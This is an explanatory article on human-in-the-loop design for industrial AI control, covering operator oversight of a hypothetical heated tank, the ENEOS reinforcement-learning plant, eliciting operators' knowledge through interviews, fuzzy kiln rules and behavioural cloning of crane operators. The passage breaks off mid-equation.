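# Human-in-the-loop design for physical AI: operator knowledge in training and the effect of human involvement on safety

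## Where people stand in an industrial AI system

Physical AI means systems with learned components whose outputs move machines or change a physical process, such as a program that sets a furnace's temperature or steers a robot arm. Human-in-the-loop design is the practice of giving people specific tasks in building and running such systems. In a factory or chemical plant, these people are mostly operators, who run a machine or process during a shift, and technicians, who inspect, repair and adjust the equipment. They usually did this work before the AI arrived, and manuals don't record everything they know about it. Engineers therefore want to use that knowledge in training and tuning the system. They also want to know whether the plant becomes safer when a person approves the running system's actions, monitors it or takes over from it. These are largely separate matters, because an operator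 who teaches the system well may still supervise it poorly.

The term "physical AI" is new and has no settled definition, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges in *Physical AI* (2026). The team defines it as the capacity of an artificial system to perceive physical conditions, represent how its actions will affect them, and intervene through physical interfaces, using feedback to guide what it does next. Commands to existing equipment count as intervention, so a system doesn't need a robot body. The team's example is a learned controller that shaped the plasma in a fusion experiment. The World Economic Forum (2025) applies the term mainly to smarter industrial robots. The broader definition fits process plants better, because the moving part there is often a valve.

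### A heated tank

A hypothetical tank, similar to a system that a chemical plant in Japan runs, has to keep a liquid product at about 80 °C. A pump brings in cold feed, a stirrer mixes it, and steam heats it through a coil. Sensors measure the temperature, the liquid level and the steam pressure. A controller, which is an ordinary program with no learned components, opens and closes the steam valve to hold the temperature at a setpoint, the target value chosen by the plant.

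Every ten minutes, an AI uses the last hour of readings and the production plan to propose a new setpoint for the controller. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn these inputs into a proposal. Engineers can write a policy by hand, or an algorithm can learn one from data. The plant accepts proposals only between 76 and 86 °C, and only while the feed is of the usual kind. These conditions are the AI's operating envelope. An operator monitors the tank and thirty other pieces of equipment on her screens, and a technician calibrates the sensors and repairs the valve.

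The last component is an interlock, an automatic device that blocks or stops a dangerous action regardless of what the controller or the operator commands. This one has its own temperature switch and shut-off valve, and it cuts the steam at 95 °C. The textbook chapter *Safety Instrumented Functions and Systems* describes this kind of system, in which a sensor, a decision unit and a final device together bring a process to a safe condition, as protection beyond what a properly working control system offers. The separate parts matter because if the interlock took its reading from the controller's probe, and that probe read fifteen degrees low, the liquid could reach 95 °C while both devices registered 80.

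### From measurement to action

Every automatic control function has the same skeleton, as E2G's *Engineering 101* explains: a sensor measures, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, and a final element, usually a valve, corrects the difference. NIST's *Control Loop* adds what keeps the cycle turning: disturbances change the process, the sensors pick up the change, and the controller calculates again. For the tank, a very simple version of the calculation would be

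valve opening (%) = 40 + 5 × (setpoint − measured temperature)

The probe reads 78 °C and the setpoint is 80. The controller opens the valve to 50%, more steam flows, the liquid warms, and a second later the controller repeats the sum. (Real controllers also allow for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing.)

The AI works on a ten-minute cycle around the one-second cycle that controls the valve. A colder batch of feed is due, so the AI proposes a target of 83 °C. If the proposal goes through, the difference between the target and the measured temperature grows from two degrees to five, and the valve opens to 65%. That single changed number sends much more steam through the coil. The interlock does nothing, as on almost every other day of the year. A person could keep up with the ten-minute cycle but could not approve each step of the one-second cycle.

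### Six points of entry

A person can enter this arrangement at six points:

1. Before deployment, the operator tells the engineers how she runs the tank, and they build that into the training data, the goals or the limits.
2. During training, she corrects proposals on a simulator or on the tank itself, and her corrections become further training data.
3. In service, she approves or rejects each setpoint before it takes effect.
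4. Alternatively, setpoints take effect by themselves while she watches, with the power to stop the AI.
5. After a failure, she takes over and runs the tank by hand.
6. The technician recalibrates the probe or frees a sticking valve, and so changes the tank that the AI learned to run.

Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues (2021), in *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments*, listed roles for people that range from labelling data and constraining a model to choosing among its recommendations in service. In a basic experiment, they also took 400 pictures of good and bad products, trained an image classifier on 200 of them and used the rest to check it. They then simulated adding human labelling and extra training on hard cases, which improved performance. This is evidence that people can supply useful knowledge to a model, but it does not show whether someone at the production line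 would catch the classifier's mistakes.

The Japanese plant, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, shows most of the points in sequence. At one purification tower at the Yokkaichi site, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this. ENEOS and the automation firm Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and used it to train an AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a formula, the reward function, scores the results. Takamitsu Matsubara, an academic quoted in Yokogawa's announcement (2023), credits the result's reliability to the process-control knowledge in that formula. Engineers then checked the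 AI's behaviour and retrained it when they could not explain a move or see an energy gain. For six months, operators read its proposals and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The AI moved the valves directly only after this period, and within rule-based limits. The existing interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI system ran the tower for 840 hours without a manual takeover or an off-specification product. Over the following year, the tower used about 40% less steam than under manual control. These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. They are good evidence that the tower can run under AI control, but a few years of data from one tower provide very little evidence about rare accidents.

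### What the operator knows

Some of what operators know is easy to pass on. An operator heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding what to do, whether or not it is written down. At the tank, one might be to raise the setpoint two degrees before starting the pump if the feed has stood outdoors on a frosty night. An engineer can program that rule in an afternoon, but it may leave out the cases in which the operator would ignore it.

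Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, an operator can tell from the sound of the stirrer that a batch is thickening, ten minutes before any reading moves. If an engineer asks what she hears, she answers that it sounds heavy. The tank has no microphone, so its records do not contain the sound, and a model trained on those records cannot recover it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from nine national agencies, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, advises plants to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or otherwise sense.

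A workaround is a local practice that departs from the official procedure or design to get the work done. Suppose the steam valve sticks at around 40% open. Under the official procedure, the operator should leave it in automatic and report the fault. The night shift has found it quicker to switch to manual, jerk the valve open to 60% and switch back. This keeps the tank warm, but the log shows a burst of steam with no explanation.

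### In the loop and on the loop

An operator is in the loop if the system needs her action or approval before it acts, and on the loop if it acts unless she stops it. Suppose the AI proposes raising a setpoint from 80 °C to 83 °C while she is busy with an alarm on another unit. If she is in the loop, the setpoint stays at 80 until she answers. If she is on the loop, it moves to 83 unless she intervenes. Moore (2026), in *AI Systems May Be Creating Hidden Risk on the Factory Floor*, quotes Chris Draper, head of the company morriganAI, who makes the same distinction and adds a third case, out of the loop, in which nobody can intervene. His example is a driverless taxi whose passenger has no controls.

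The same operator can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. She may have to approve every setpoint for a tank while only supervising the steam valve, which the controller moves every second without her. Delaying an approval can also affect the process, because the old setpoint stays in force while the feed, the weather and the steam pressure keep changing.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, instead sort the arrangements by how far the person's answer can alter the result. They model the system as a program that can pause and fetch an answer from outside. A person who can only stop the program or let it finish does "trivial monitoring". One who makes the final choice among options performs an "endpoint action", and one whose answers repeatedly feed back into the computation has an "involved interaction". By this measure, an operator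 who may only accept or refuse 83 °C is a trivial monitor, even though the system waits for her. She gains influence if she can tell the AI that the feed is late and get a new proposal. Chiodo and colleagues expect involved arrangements to have the most potential for safety but to behave less predictably. They argue this from the formal model and do not measure it.

The operator has to judge the AI's proposed action as well as its reading of the tank. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give in plants, separates the diagnosis from the proposed action. Even if the AI is right that the batch is thickening, a higher setpoint may break the plant's procedures or alarm rules, or exceed the operator's authority.

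### The dispute over the human safeguard

Some engineers and vendors see the person as the last and most adaptable safeguard. In guidance that the NSA (2025) announced that December, CISA and its partner agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They expect operators to supply context, catch the AI's errors and stay in practice for emergencies, and they advise plants to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop. European law also requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Vendors tend to want people involved in fewer decisions. In Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, Dayan Rodriguez of Microsoft describes "autonomy with guardrails", in which people handle only the critical decisions. The argument for keeping a person as a safeguard is that designers cannot list every situation in advance. For example, an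 operator can smell a leak, while the tank's interlock responds only to a temperature of 95 °C.

Draper holds nearly the opposite view of people who watch. He calls on-the-loop systems "incredibly dangerous" and would never have one in production, because the human safeguard deteriorates as the machine improves. If a system is right 80% of the time, he says, people come to assume it is right and miss most of the other 20%. In a hundred proposals for the tank, that would let more than ten bad setpoints through, though his percentages are illustrative, not measured. He regards true in-the-loop approval as safe but slow. *Manufacturing Today* also questions the safety of approval, because employees who have accepted hundreds of accurate recommendations may stop examining them, making their role "ceremonial". Researchers call this reduced checking automation complacency. Chiodo and colleagues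 cite Elish's further concern that the person ends up as a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and so helps a faulty system stay in use.

Others would rely on independent automatic devices for protection and give people different work. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS told Control Global that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends enforcing limits on speed, force and motion, and moving a machine to a safe state when it nears them. People then set the limits, look into unfamiliar cases and maintain the equipment. But an interlock covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and somebody has to test it. ENEOS still let operators stop the AI, though operators may hesitate to use such a power. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators telephoned during the 35-day run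 to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about the particular plant, most obviously how much time the operator has to respond. If a fault heats the tank from 83 °C at half a degree a minute, she has 24 minutes before the interlock trips, but at six degrees a minute she has two. CISA and ASD's ACSC themselves warn that where AI acts directly on equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice, and that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills needed for a takeover. It also matters whether the operator has any information that the automatic devices lack. Safety engineers account for such factors in a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when needed, and they assign one to human responses as well.

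### Preventing harm, causing it and being exposed to it

A person working with an industrial AI system can prevent harm, cause it, or be exposed to it, and claims about "the human factor" often conflate the three. The operator prevents harm when she refuses the proposed 86 °C because she knows that the probe reads low. She causes harm when she refuses a sound proposal or jerks the sticking valve too far. Some risky interventions are deliberate. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a plant operator who ignores an AI's warning about a failing pump, perhaps with a spare already at hand, to find out whether the warning was right. She accepts some risk of a breakdown to learn about the AI's reliability. People can also be exposed to harm without making any decision about the AI, as when a technician who opens a steam fitting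 is scalded because of a fault that he had no part in.

Yokogawa claims that ending manual inputs at Yokkaichi helped to prevent human error, reduced stress and improved safety. This claim concerns the harm operators cause, and the company does not report how well they now catch the AI's mistakes. It also gives no count of errors or injuries before and after the change. A single change can also improve safety in one way and reduce it in another. If a plant stops sending an operator out to a tank because the AI reads the gauges, she is no longer near the steam, but nobody is there to hear a problem with the stirrer.

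## Asking operators what they know

The most direct way to get an operator's knowledge into an AI system is to ask her for it before training. But general questions tend to get general answers. If an engineer asks how she runs the heated tank, she will probably recite the official procedure: hold 80 °C, check the level, report faults. BIC Magazine's *The competitive advantage of experience*, an opinion piece for the refinery trade, makes the same point about people who plan maintenance shutdowns. Asking a planner how to build a schedule gets you a procedure, and you learn more by asking which three mistakes have derailed a shutdown and how people prevented them.

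Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods for asking experts better questions. An analyst questions or observes an expert on one specific task, then writes down the steps, the decisions and the cues behind them, including mental steps that a video would not show. Analysts usually start by reading about the work. *Protocols for CTA*, a handbook of these methods, describes studying manuals and technical reports as necessary because it familiarises the analyst with the work.

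### One night at the tank

Gary Klein's research group developed the best-known of these interviews, the critical decision method, while studying fire commanders in the 1980s. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes the method as extending a 1954 technique for studying critical incidents by adding questions about what the expert perceived and how typical the situation seemed.

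The method is based on a theory of how experts decide. According to *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), an experienced commander recognises a fire as being of a familiar kind. He then knows what to aim for, what to watch and how to respond, without listing and comparing options. He adjusts or rejects the usual response if it looks unworkable. If that is right, it is safer for an interviewer to ask what he noticed than which options he weighed, because the second question may lead him to describe a comparison he never made.

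For the tank, the interview might go as follows (the answers are invented).

The interviewer first asks for a real incident. Klein and MacGregor looked for recent ones, usually from the previous three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. The operator picks a frosty night in February when a batch started to thicken. She tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly listens, which in the firefighter studies seemed to make people more cooperative. The two of them then go back over the story and build a timeline:

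- 02:10: The pump starts on a batch of feed that has stood outdoors.
- 02:20: On her round, the operator hears the stirrer labouring. Every reading is normal.
- 02:22: She raises the setpoint from 80 °C to 83 °C.
- 02:32: The temperature reading falls to 78 °C.
- 02:50: The reading is back at 81 °C and rising. She lowers the setpoint to 80.

The interviewer then turns to the decision points, the moments when the operator, or somebody with less experience, could have done something else. There are two, at 02:22 and 02:50, and at each one the interviewer asks about cues, causes, alternatives and missing information. (In the firefighter interviews, a typical cue was the colour of the smoke, which indicated how hot the fire was.) The operator says the stirrer sounded heavy and there was frost on the feed drum. She chose 83 rather than 86 because a bigger jump overheats the liquid next to the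 coil.

The interviewer then asks what the operator would have done if the feed had come from indoors. She says she would have suspected the stirrer's bearings and called the technician, since heat wouldn't have helped. Asked what a new operator would have missed, she says he would have been at his screen, where everything looked normal. Later he would have left the setpoint at 83 until the reading reached it, and the temperature would have overshot.

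An hour of this gives the engineers several things that the procedure does not contain:

| What the operator reports | What the engineers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The stirrer labours before any reading moves | Measure the stirrer motor's current and feed it to the AI |
| Frosted feed and a heavy stirrer: raise the setpoint three degrees | Write a candidate rule and try it on the simulator |
| Warm feed and a heavy stirrer: call the technician | Stop the AI from adding heat in this case |
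| Lower the setpoint before the temperature gets there | Test the AI's policy for overshoot |

They still don't know what "heavy" sounds like, and motor current may be a poor substitute for the sound. The account also relies on memory. The plant's log can confirm that the setpoint changed at 02:22, but not why. Klein and MacGregor report that people seem to remember such incidents well even after a year. But they also describe their analysis of the decision points as largely inferential, so a second analyst might identify different decision points in the same night.

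Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill when choosing experts to interview, that the most expert people may be too busy, and that some of the best qualified may stay away because they dislike talking. Experts may also avoid contradicting each other in public, so separate interviews are likely to reveal more than a meeting of the whole shift.

### How much experts leave out

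The best measurements come from surgery, where researchers can film an expert teaching a procedure and count what the expert mentions. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy for *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008). They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards let them add anything they had left out. An analyst then went through the film with each surgeon, asking detailed questions, and used the answers to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and 14 decision points.

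While teaching, the surgeons mentioned between 46% and 61% of the steps, explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of the steps, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions. All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to automation in the psychological sense, in which a skill practiced for years no longer needs conscious attention and the expert loses access to its parts.

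That explanation may be right, but the count alone doesn't establish it. The checklist includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might well skip as too obvious to mention. The checklist also came from the same three surgeons, through one analyst, with no outside standard for completeness. If all three forgot a step in every interview, it never entered the list, and the true omission rate is higher than the measured one.

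*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the windpipe. Three other surgeons helped establish the reference list. The teaching experts left out an average of 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Detailed questioning designed to draw out the missing steps raised the share they described from 44% to 66%, which still left out about a third.

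Each experiment included only three surgeons, all at one university, which is too few for a chemical plant to use the percentages in its planning. The more useful finding is the general pattern that experts named actions more readily than they explained them and left out many of their decisions, which are most of the information an AI needs to propose setpoints.

People perform better after lessons built on cognitive task analysis, which suggests that the analysis recovers useful knowledge. Across pooled training studies, these lessons beat lessons from other sources by 0.87 standard deviations on average. If scores were normally distributed, that would put the average trainee ahead of about 81% of the comparison group. However, the pool was small, and the effect varied considerably with the method and setting. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, add that in earlier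 studies the trainees who received the better content also received differently designed lessons. Some of the gain may therefore be due to the teaching.

Missing information is a bigger problem when programming machines than when training people. A trainee who learns 66% of a procedure can fill in some of the rest through practice, common sense and questions to colleagues, but a program that follows written rules cannot.

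### Turning rules into a controller

Cement makers were among the first to run a large industrial process on operators' rules. A cement kiln is a long, slowly rotating furnace that turns ground limestone and clay into hard lumps called clinker. Every few minutes, its operator may have to consider up to twenty variables and their trends over the past few hours. Engineers first tried to automate the job with mathematical models of the kiln. The results were disappointing and never reached the market, according to the patent *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*.

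In the mid-1970s, engineers at the Danish firm F. L. Smidth took another approach. They wrote down the experience of kiln operators as rules in ordinary words and had a computer apply them. They drew on Ebrahim Mamdani's experiments with a rule-controlled steam engine and existing rules of thumb for running kilns by hand. L. P. Holmblad and J.-J. Østergaard described the approach in a 1982 article. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* dates the first trials at a cement plant to 1978.

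Operators use words such as "slightly low", but a computer needs numbers. Fuzzy logic handles this by letting a statement be true to a degree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the operators agree that 1,450 °C is exactly right for a kiln and that 1,430 °C is a clear case of "slightly low". At 1,438 °C, the kiln is 12/20 of the way from "right" to "slightly low", so "slightly low" is true to degree 0.6 and "right" to degree 0.4. Oxygen in the exhaust gas, which shows whether the fuel is getting enough air, is close to its usual level, so "oxygen normal" is true to degree 0.8.

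The operators have given two rules:

1. If the temperature is slightly low and oxygen is normal, increase fuel by 2%.
2. If the temperature is right and oxygen is normal, leave the fuel alone.

Each rule applies only as far as its weakest condition holds, so the program takes the smaller of the two degrees. Rule one applies with strength min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 and rule two with strength min(0.4, 0.8) = 0.4. The program then takes an average of the two recommendations, weighted by strength:

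fuel change = (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0%) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = +1.2%

The fuzzy version adjusts the fuel smoothly, so a one-degree change in temperature near 1,440 °C changes the fuel increase by only 0.1 percentage points. If the program instead treated everything below 1,440 °C as "slightly low" and everything above as "right", a reading that wavered around that point would switch the increase between 2% and nothing.

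Such a controller fails when none of its rules apply. In the example, if oxygen drops so far that "normal" is true to degree 0, both rules have strength 0, the average becomes zero divided by zero, and the program produces no output. Engineers then have to ask the operators what they do when oxygen is low. Three words each for temperature and oxygen give only nine combinations to ask about, but three words for each of twenty variables give about 3.5 billion, so engineers have to work with a few variables at a time and hope that the operators have mentioned the combinations that matter.

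In practice, the approach worked well enough for ordinary production. Skjøth (1984), of the Oregon Portland Cement Company, described a fuzzy controller that took over the coordinating decisions operators used to make on a kiln producing 1,500 tons a day. He reported smaller fluctuations and steadier running. This is the company's own account, and operator knowledge may not deserve all the credit. The engineers also used statistical analysis to work out how changes in the process variables were related. Part of the benefit came from consistency, since the kiln no longer ran differently depending on whose philosophy prevailed on that shift, and even a mediocre rule could bring some of that benefit if applied the same way every hour.

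### Why the rules were hard to collect and keep

A fuzzy kiln controller is a kind of expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from experts. Researchers hoped to build such systems for many skilled jobs, but getting the rules from experts was slow and expensive. This problem became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. The tank's operator looks after 31 pieces of equipment. If each involves three hours of expertise, the analysis takes at least 2,790 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work, before anyone writes code. Flynn (2012) compared two forms of cognitive task analysis and found that the lighter one took 26 hours and cost about $1,570, compared with 78.5 hours and $5,240 for the fuller one. The lighter form also identified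 more decision steps, 35 compared with 28. These counts don't show whether the steps were the right ones, but they suggest that some of the fuller form's expense was unnecessary.

The work of maintaining rules is harder to reduce. If technicians fit a stronger motor to the tank's stirrer, it no longer labours when the batch thickens, and the operator's rule stops working without any error message. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that written knowledge may be out of date by the time an organisation shares it. New rules can also conflict with old ones. For example, a rule that adds heat on frosty nights conflicts with an existing rule that lowers the setpoint whenever steam pressure is low, if both conditions occur together. A set of 50 rules contains 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and each new rule adds at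 least 50 more.

The kiln engineers had an easier task than most because they dealt with one type of machine, a modest number of instruments and operators who already shared a vocabulary. F. L. Smidth could presumably also reuse much of its work from one plant to the next, whereas a rule about how one tank behaves on frosty mornings is useful to only one customer.

The interview methods outlasted the first expert systems. Militello (2026), who helped develop a set of these methods as machines took over the physical parts of work, describes a recent version for designing teams of people and autonomous machines.

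### Interviews and rules from language models

Language models could remove much of the labour of collecting operators' knowledge by questioning every operator at the end of every shift, asking follow-up questions and drafting the rules overnight. Cho and colleagues cite two projects from 2025, by Zuin and colleagues and by Kuks and colleagues, in which language models interact with employees to collect information scattered across an organisation. Cho and colleagues consider it an open question how well the knowledge that language models extract supports later decisions.

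Cho and colleagues tested this in their own experiment on maths tutoring, though the model did not interview anyone. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors, turned their accounts into a three-step guide for responding to a child's mistake, and collected expert replies to real mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 tutoring conversations from that collection, including both the novice and the expert replies, and asked it to work out how the experts think. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, showed them one of several guides or none, and had each of them reply to five mistakes. The analysis covered 456 participants.

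GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. Novices scored 0.84 points below the experts without a guide, 0.43 points below with the guide from the interviews, and about the same as the experts with the guide that GPT-4o had drawn from the conversations. So the guide based on the experts' behaviour worked better than the one based on their explanations, which fits the surgical findings.

The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The advantage of GPT-4o's guide over the interview guide came mainly from warmer replies. GPT-4o's guide included separate steps for acknowledging the child's effort and for ending with encouragement, whereas the interview guide listed encouragement among many options. The replies from the two groups of novices did not differ significantly in usefulness. GPT-4o scored the main results, and eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 conversations as a check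 on the scoring. Nobody measured whether any child went on to solve the problem. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the interview guide. A language model's training data contains far more advice on teaching arithmetic than on one particular tank.

The larger obstacle for a plant is that the tank's log doesn't include the sound of the stirrer, whereas a tutoring transcript contains almost everything the tutor reacted to. A language model that had only the log could easily invent a plausible reason for the 02:22 setpoint change, such as the time of night. Somebody still has to ask the operator for this kind of knowledge, though a model could help by picking out the odd setpoint changes and asking her about them while she remembers.

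One finding that probably does carry over is that the quality of GPT-4o's replies fell when Cho and colleagues made it fit its guide into three steps to match the experts' version. The foreword to Klein and MacGregor's 1988 report contains a similar complaint about methods that force an expert's account into the format a computer expects. It seems wise to record the operator's full account before converting it into rules.

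Any rule that a language model writes must then be tested against what happens at the plant. Suppose the model condenses the February story into "if the feed is cold, raise the setpoint three degrees" and leaves out the stirrer. The engineers can run that rule over last winter's records. If it would have raised the setpoint on 40 nights and the operators did so on only 12, the engineers can ask them about the other 28. A simulator can then show whether the corrected rule produces less off-specification product. This check takes little effort, but evidence of it from working plants is hard to find. TechTarget's *AI could save manufacturing from the baby boomer exodus*, for example, relays a software company's claim to capture factory workers' instincts and "tribal" knowledge, but offers no measurements.

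Even willing experts can describe their work incorrectly. For instance, crane operators' descriptions of their work have differed from their recorded actions. Technicians' written notes provide another account for comparison, but they also have gaps.

### Reasons to hold back

The surgeons in these studies had no obvious reason to withhold anything, and they still left out half or more. An operator who is helping to automate her own job may have several reasons. Her knowledge makes her hard to replace, and she can't take it back once she shares it. Some of it may also get her into trouble. If she explains how the night shift jerks open a sticking steam valve, for example, she admits to breaking procedure. Prompting helps experts recall knowledge they have forgotten they have, but it is much less effective when they have decided to withhold it. The interviewer may not notice the difference,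 because an operator who recites the official procedure sounds cooperative.

Vendors tend to answer that nobody will lose out. Alex Sandoval, the chief executive whose company makes the software in the TechTarget piece, says such systems will "augment" workers, not replace them, but concedes that the most repetitive manual tasks are disappearing. His assurance does not bind an operator's employer, and she can reasonably ask which of her tasks he means.

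BIC Magazine suggests recognising experienced employees for what they leave to the next generation. This costs little, and putting an operator's name beside a rule tells engineers whom to ask when the rule gives a wrong result. But recognition is unlikely to outweigh a threat to her income. Suppose the plant offers her $500 for a week of interviews, and she thinks the interviews raise her chance of losing a $60,000 job by five percentage points. Her expected loss in the first year alone is $3,000. A written commitment that nobody will lose a job or pay because of the system would change this calculation far more than a bigger bonus would, provided she believes it. This argument is based on incentives, and neither trade article offers data on how much more workers disclose under such terms.

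Before an operator consents to an interview, she needs to know who will read the transcript, whether a manager can use it to discipline her or judge her performance, and what happens if she changes her mind. Engineers can delete a written rule in minutes, but if they have trained a neural network on her interviews, removing her contribution may mean retraining it without them. The plant has to decide how it will handle withdrawal before the first interview, while she can still refuse.

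## Learning from recorded operator actions

Instead of asking an operator to explain her work, engineers can also record her doing it and use the record, called a demonstration, as training data. Many plants already have years of such records because their control systems log readings and setpoint changes. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to choose the action that the operator chose in the same situation. The computer scientist Donald Michie coined the term, though Suc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, think the idea was probably first tried in a 1964 experiment.

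Cloning is a form of supervised learning, which means that every training example comes with the answer attached. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, a Slovene overview of the method, write the goal as a function: action = f(state). For the heated tank, the state could be the last hour of readings and the action the setpoint that the operator picked. The program adjusts the function to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from hers. A common choice is

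loss = average of (setpoint the model proposes − setpoint the operator chose)²

Suppose the operator chose 83 °C in one record and 80 °C in another, and the model proposes 81 °C both times. Its errors are two degrees and one degree, so the loss, which is the mean squared error, is (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5. This loss doesn't measure product quality, so a model could reach a loss of zero by copying bad setpoints perfectly.

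### The crane experiments

A container crane carries its load on a rope that hangs from a moving trolley. When the trolley speeds up or brakes, the load swings, and the operator can't set it down until the swinging stops. Beginners therefore go slowly. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes how experienced operators instead start the trolley, slow down so that the load overtakes it, and then speed up to catch the load just above the target. This task was difficult to handle with conventional control theory, and some operators outperformed the automatic systems.

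Urbančič and Bratko (1994), in *Reconstructing Human Skill with Machine Learning*, tried to copy the skill of crane operators. They used a simulator with the same dimensions and masses as the real cranes in the port of Koper, Slovenia. The simulator recorded the trolley's position and speed, the rope's angle and length, and how fast the angle and length were changing. The operator controlled a horizontal force on the trolley and a force along the rope. The task was to bring the load to the target as fast as possible and leave it hanging still.

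The operators were volunteers who learned on the simulator, not dockworkers. Suc and Bratko mention six students, while Sammut counts twelve volunteers, six of whom saw an animated crane and six only instruments. The second group didn't know they were operating a crane but did just as well. Urbančič (2001), in *Learning and understanding human skill*, describes six people who trained on the instrument version. They had to bring six columns on a screen into their target zones and hold them there for eight seconds, and an attempt failed after three minutes. Each person made 200 attempts, which took eight to ten hours in total. All six eventually succeeded, some with fast, risky styles and others with slow, reliable ones.

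The researchers also asked operators to describe their skill well enough to teach a novice or write a control program. Bratko reports in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that no program based on these descriptions worked. One operator gave precise forces but also said to act "a little before" the next peak of a swing, which a program can't do unless it can predict the peak. Urbančič adds that people's descriptions can contradict the recordings of what they did.

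Their advice did help some human learners. After the six volunteers compared notes, each made another 50 attempts, and two improved significantly. One cut his best time from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds and credited the improvement to one number he hadn't known before. Another found the advice confusing and didn't improve.

In a related experiment, two students who had learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart spent about a week writing programs to do the same, but none of the programs worked. One of the students later ran a learning program on two ten-second recordings of himself balancing the pole, and it produced several controllers that worked. This comparison favours the recordings somewhat, because by then he knew what the system was, had an animated display and took special care to demonstrate cleanly.

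For the crane, Urbančič and Bratko gave the recordings to programs that build regression trees. A regression tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the rope angle is above a certain value, and ends in a number or a formula for the force. Some of these clones completed the task, but even a slightly different starting position could cause them serious problems. Urbančič and Bratko (1995) attribute this partly to recordings that covered few of the crane's possible states but, more importantly in their view, to the clones reacting to each moment without any representation of the operator's goals. Suc and Bratko add that typically well under half of the clones produced in this kind of research succeeded. The most useful recordings for regression trees came from the slower, more cautious operators, so a plant's fastest worker may not be the best one to record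 for a simple clone.

### Clones that outperform the operator

Some clones did the job better than the people they copied, which researchers call the clean-up effect. An operator's recording contains slips, hesitations and corrections for moments of inattention. A learning program that looks for patterns across thousands of examples tends to discard these as noise and keep what the operator usually does. Sammut's team saw this in a flight simulator, where three people flew the same route 30 times each, producing about 90,000 recorded events, and the clones trained on these recordings flew very smoothly.

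Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, compared a human pilot with a behavioural clone on level turns in a simulated F-16. The pilot, one of the researchers, flew 90 turns, half to build the clone and half to check it. On the check flights, the pilot strayed from the intended climb rate by 194 feet per minute on average, and the clone by 94. The clone also held the bank angle more closely, but it was worse at holding altitude, straying by 34 feet compared with the pilot's 21. A version built with different learning software was more accurate than the pilot on all three measures.

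Among these experiments, the closest to factory work was Kerr and Kibira's, which trained a program to copy a person who assigned staff to stations on a telephone assembly line. Sammut reports that they trained it on 200 shifts and tested it on 25 simulated shifts with random disruptions. It outperformed a conventional scheduling program and did at least as well as the person.

Cleaning up works on mistakes that vary. If the tank's operator sometimes lowers the setpoint too early and sometimes too late, a clone will tend to lower it at a time in between. If she always lowers it too late, the clone will learn to do the same. Averaging can also make a clone worse when two people use different methods. One pilot in the flight simulator might hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, and a mixture of the two may be worse than either. Urbančič and Bratko (1995) report that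 all the researchers in the field advised against combining recordings from different operators. A plant with five shifts may therefore have to choose which operator to copy, or train five clones and compare them.

### Separating the path from the machine

Suc and Bratko later split the problem in two. One program learned the path that the operator was trying to follow, and another learned how the crane responds to forces. At each moment, the controller looked up where the operator would want the trolley to be going and then calculated the force that would achieve it. From one recording of the fastest operator, they obtained this rule for the trolley:

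desired speed = 0.902 + 0.090X − 0.0018X² + 0.050φ

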